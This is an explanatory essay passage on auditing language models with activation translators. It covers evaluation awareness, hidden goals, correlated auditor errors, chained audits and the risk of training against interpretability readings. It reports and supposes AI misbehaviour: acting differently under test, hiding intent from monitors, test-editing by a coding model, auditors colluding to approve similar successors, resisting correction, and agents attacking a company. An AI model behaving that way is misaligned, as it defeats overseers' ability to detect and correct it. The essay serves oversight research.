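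Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just analyzed a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together, these comparisons make it likely that the NLA detects something related to evaluation awareness, but they don't show that its percentages are accurate. The measure counts a conversation as aware if any of 50 explanations mentions a test, so it is sensitive to rare mistakes. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations would be flagged (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure can also miss a brief suspicion. If only 1% of tokens showed awareness, a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

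Such misses happened on the blackmail test, where the NLA detected less awareness than the model had stated in writing. This was the only evaluation on which the model mentioned being tested more than 5% of the time. Part of the reason may be that the statements took up only a small part of responses that were thousands of tokens long. But that can't be the whole reason, because even tokens right next to a written statement produced explanations with no sign of awareness. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

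The readings also don't show what kind of state the NLA has detected. On SWE-bench Verified, some explanations named the benchmark. The model may have believed it was being tested, or the format may only have activated a concept the model had learned from public examples.

The researchers could also have asked the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because asking can prompt the model to draw new conclusions and relies on it to answer honestly. They accept that simple probes might also detect unspoken awareness.

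To test whether Opus 4.6 behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that this modestly increased some misbehavior, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, wondering about a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case the suppression also removed a useful safeguard.

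### A laboratory examining its own model

Anthropic again used a translator in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the audit that produced the case of the false "No_macro_used" flag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model has sections on unspoken awareness of evaluations and of graders. According to the notes in *White-Box Interpretability*, the translator was an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic again relied on concepts that recurred at several positions. A concept could also recur because of a bias that the translator shares with its target or applies at every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA checks for unspoken evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits.

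In both audits, Anthropic examined its own model with a translator it had built, and decided whether and how to release the model. In the NLA studies, Claude models were the target, the translator and the grader. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding its models safe, and an auditor who trains a translator makes many choices that could affect the result, such as which layer and tokens to read and which grading rules to use.

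There are some checks on this. According to the Opus 4.6 card, outside testers including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research ran some of the evaluations, and Anthropic ran the rest. Anthropic has also published results that count against its tools, including the blackmail readings and the saboteurs that its automated auditor missed. Outside researchers can examine the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, as Lek and colleagues did when they measured confabulation. But they can't repeat the audits of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview because they don't have access to those models' activations.

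## Trusting a translator when the system is more capable than its overseers

Researchers can test a translator on goals they planted in a model, or trace its hints back to the training data, but both checks get weaker as the target model becomes more capable than the people examining it. Researchers may be unable to follow the target's reasoning, recognize what is harmful in its plan, or build a test that it mistakes for real use. They then have to rely mainly on what they know about the translator to decide how far to trust a translation.

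According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned in November 2026 that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold for limiting development would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

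### A copy or an outsider

A developer can build a translator from a copy of the target or from a separate model. A copy already uses the target's concepts, so it may understand activations that a weaker model would misread. But it may also share the target's mistakes, and it starts out with any hidden aim the target has. A weaker, separate model is less likely to share that aim, but it may miss important information in the activations.

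An NLA's reconstruction reward gives only limited protection against a verbalizer that leaves something out. If a hidden aim accounts for 1% of the variance in the target's activations, a verbalizer that never mentions the aim loses at most that 1% in reconstruction.

The best evidence for using a copy comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025), which trained several models to explain the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received a direction in the target's activations and learned to describe the text that activates it. The training examples were sparse autoencoder features that already had descriptions.

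The researchers then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activations, which they had not been trained on. An AI judge scored the feature descriptions by comparing them with existing ones. For whole activations, the researchers used the same kind of score as OpenAI's 2023 neuron study, which measures how well another model can predict the real responses from the description. Both scores go up to 100.

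| Explainer | Relation to the target | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | Previous version | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | Similar size, different developer | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Much larger relative | 64 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations matched first | Much larger relative | 74 | 34 |

The larger model did worse than the copy despite being more capable. It improved a lot when given a converter trained to map the target's activations onto its own. This suggests that much of the copy's advantage comes from representing things the same way as the target, not from a special ability to introspect. The previous version, which presumably represents things in a similar way, did about as well as the copy.

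A copy of the target also needs fewer training examples. With less than 1% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. This could matter for a very capable target, because people may be able to label only a few of its activations correctly.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the explainers had to predict the effect of a change. In one test, Qwen3-8B read "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". A trained copy of Qwen predicted the result exactly in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for a trained Llama and 5% for an untrained Qwen. When asked how removing a hint would change Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question, the three models scored 83%, 58% and 9%. The trained copy may have had an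 easier task here, since it could answer the question itself without the hint.

These results show that a copy can understand its target better than an outsider does. The experiments didn't test whether the copy would honestly report a hidden aim, since the questions were about features and outputs and the target had nothing to hide. Li and colleagues also warn that models that understand their own workings better might become better at deception, for example by behaving differently when they recognize an evaluation.

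Being close to the target can also make a translator worse. In the secret-word experiments by Bersia and Gaintseva, oracles trained on the activations of a model with a secret often failed to name that secret. Even when close associations counted as correct, these oracles succeeded only 51% of the time, compared with 99% for oracles trained on an unmodified model. The oracles that missed the secret often put most of their probability on a wrong word, so an auditor could not have relied on low confidence as a warning.

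The previous version of a target may be a good compromise, since it may predate a bad aim and still share many of the target's concepts. But the result for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 may not hold across a large jump in capability, because the two models are the same size and closely related. Using an earlier version also doesn't protect against an aim that both versions learned from the same pretraining data.

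### When models make the same mistakes

A separate translator or auditor is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the target. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often this is true of language models. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers adjusted for the agreement expected by chance:

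similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions and both right on about 810, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both wrong on 55, they are both right on 855, and the observed agreement is 91%. The similarity is then (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The study's measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

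The researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Shared mistakes could explain this without favoritism, because a judge with the same false belief as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right.

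Choosing a model from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI auditors will become more likely to share the target's mistakes as people come to depend on them more.

This evidence is indirect. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and none of the models read activations or looked for hidden aims. Two models that make the same factual mistakes don't necessarily have the same goals.

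The same study gives a reason to keep weaker outsiders involved. The researchers had small models, already trained for a task, label examples for larger ones. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average and gained 7.4 percentage points, although their teachers were only 4.1 points above that starting level. They tended to gain more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. A weaker model can therefore have information that a stronger one lacks, and an auditor might benefit from comparing its translations with those of a copy. Disagreements would identify which translations to check, though not which version was right.

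### When each generation audits the next

Overseers can try to cross a large gap in capability in small steps. They audit a system only slightly more capable than they are, using a translator they can still test. Once they trust that system, it audits a slightly more capable successor, which then audits the next. This resembles the proposal to train a sequence of reporters on successively stronger predictors, except that each step here ends in a decision about whether to trust the next auditor.

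Suppose there are ten steps, and at each one the new system has a dangerous flaw that its auditor has a 95% chance of catching. If developers fix every flaw the auditors catch, and the audits are independent, the chance of catching all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So there is about a 40% chance that at least one flaw gets through. To keep the whole chain 95% reliable, each audit would have to be about 99.5% reliable. This calculation assumes that every generation has a flaw, which is pessimistic. If only one generation in ten had one on average, each step would be safe 99.5% of the time and the whole chain about 95%.

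The audits probably would not be independent. A flawed system that passes its audit becomes the next auditor, and if its aim is to protect systems like itself, it may approve a successor with the same aim. The auditors may also share a blind spot because they come from the same data and training methods. Shared mistakes can make the 60% figure too low or too high. In the extreme case, where a single blind spot affects either every auditor or none, the chain works 95% of the time and every audit fails in the other 5%.

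Later audits may also be less reliable than earlier ones. If the chance of missing a flaw starts at 1% and doubles with each audit, the chance of catching every flaw falls to about 49% after six audits. People can measure the reliability of the first audit fairly well, but they may have to rely on AI systems to measure that of the sixth.

Cross-checks would help if the auditors' mistakes were different enough. Suppose two auditors examine each new system in the ten-step example, and either can stop it by objecting. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a flaw only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and the chance of catching all ten flaws rises from 60% to about 98%. But if a shared blind spot causes four of the five percentage points of misses, both miss a flaw about 4% of the time, and the chance of catching all ten rises only to about 66%.

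The second auditor should therefore differ from the first in substance, for example by being trained on different data or by testing behavior instead of reading activations. The oldest auditor could also examine every later generation. It would understand less of each new system, but people would have tested it most thoroughly, and no untrusted system would have approved it. At each step, researchers could plant new flaws to see whether the auditors still find them, and stop if the detection rate falls.

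### Why harmless translations should not earn a reward

If translations suggest that the target has a harmful aim, a developer might be tempted to train the target by rewarding activations that translate into something harmless. The target could earn this reward by losing the aim or by representing it in a way the translator misses. Both would earn the same reward and produce harmless translations, so the developer could no longer tell from the translations which had happened.

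Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about NLAs, that the current method trains only the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The target model stays frozen, so nothing pushes its activations toward harmless translations. Dubach predicts that a paper will use NLA translations as a reward within a year. He suggests that companies buying access to a model ask whether its developer has used them in any training signal.

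Developers already face this problem with written reasoning. OpenAI found in 2025 that when training strongly supervises a model's chain of thought, the model can learn to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. Its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader can still penalize cheating that appears in the model's actions, and monitors outside the training loop can still read the reasoning.

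The equivalent rule for activations would be to use translations for investigation and keep them out of the reward. But such a rule is easy to break by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that some graders had read the chain of thought (CoT) of recent models during training. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic. It also warns that training against interpretability readings makes those readings substantially less useful for monitoring, as happens with written reasoning.

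A developer can create the same pressure without using translations as a reward. Suppose a model has a hidden goal that the translator misses 30% of the time. The developer retrains the model whenever the translator flags it, but the retraining never removes the goal. If the audits are independent, the chance of at least one clean report in three audits is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. It would be safer to find and fix the cause, such as a faulty set of training examples, and then check the result with a tool that wasn't used in the repair.

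That second tool could be another translator that is never used in training. But if it shared the first one's blind spots, training against the first could weaken both.

Li and colleagues suggest that when a model's explanation describes the right behavior but the model doesn't follow it, a developer could train the behavior to match the explanation. This might improve the model, but a match between explanation and behavior would then be weaker evidence about the model's aims, because training had rewarded the match.

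### What an alarm and a clean report are worth

Suppose 1% of models have a hidden goal. A translator-based audit raises an alarm for 70% of those models and 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 audited models, 100 have a hidden goal and 9,900 do not.

| Result of the audit | Models with a hidden goal | Models without one | Chance of a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, 70% detection | 70 | 495 | 12% |
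| Clean report, 70% detection | 30 | 9,405 | 0.3% |
| Alarm, 5% detection | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| Clean report, 5% detection | 95 | 9,405 | 1% |

At a 70% detection rate, an alarm raises the chance of a hidden goal from 1% to about 12% (70 out of 565). Most alarms are still false, but the model deserves a closer look. A clean report lowers the chance to about 0.3% (30 out of 9,435).

If detection falls to 5%, models with and without a hidden goal trigger alarms equally often. Neither a clean report nor an alarm then changes the 1% chance that a model has a hidden goal. This could happen because the target is too capable for the translator or because training has made its activations look harmless. An auditor might not notice, since about 95% of reports would be clean whether or not detection had fallen.

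Overseers of a very capable system won't know how likely an audit is to detect a hidden goal. They may have measured a 70% detection rate on planted goals, but success in such audits already depends heavily on how researchers planted the goal. If the overseers think detection rates of 70% and 5% are equally likely, a clean report should lower their estimate of the chance of a hidden goal only to about 0.7%. They may also have reason to start with a higher estimate. If they start at 20%, a clean report leaves the chance at about 7% even with 70% detection.

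An alarm is also usually easier to investigate than a clean report, which gives an auditor nothing specific to check. If the translation mentions a particular grader or lie, the auditor can look for evidence of it. A target that acts to avoid correction has an incentive to produce clean reports, but usually none to cause alarms.

### Using translations as leads

The case for using translators anyway is that leads can be valuable even if most are wrong. Suppose an investigator has time to examine 565 of the 10,000 models thoroughly, and a thorough examination always finds any hidden goal. The investigator would find about 6 of the 100 hidden goals by choosing models at random, and 70 by following the 565 alarms. Likewise, within a single audit, a translator can help an investigator choose which moments to study out of millions of tokens.

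Like Anthropic, Dubach recommends checking recurring themes by another method, starting with behavior that ordinary tests can't explain. Li and colleagues also want high-stakes explanations checked against more rigorous techniques, including experiments that change the model or its input.

If the translation "looking for a change the reviewer will not notice" is correct, the coding model should edit the test less often, or hide the edit differently, when it expects the reviewer to read the whole file. Suppose an experiment that checks this is also 70% likely to reveal a hidden goal and 5% likely to give a false alarm, and that its errors are independent of the translator's. A second alarm would then raise the chance of a hidden goal from 12% to about 66%. Asking the same translator again would add much less, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

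Outside auditors could supply some of these checks. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Goodfire will analyze the models' internals. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi objects that these agreements give the auditors less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Separate organizations may also make the same mistakes if they rely on similar AI tools.

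Some safeguards work even if every auditor fails to detect the system's aim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards, so that one can limit the damage if another fails. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems). It now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. A translation that shows no harmful intent would be a poor reason to remove these safeguards, because they are most valuable when the translation is wrong.
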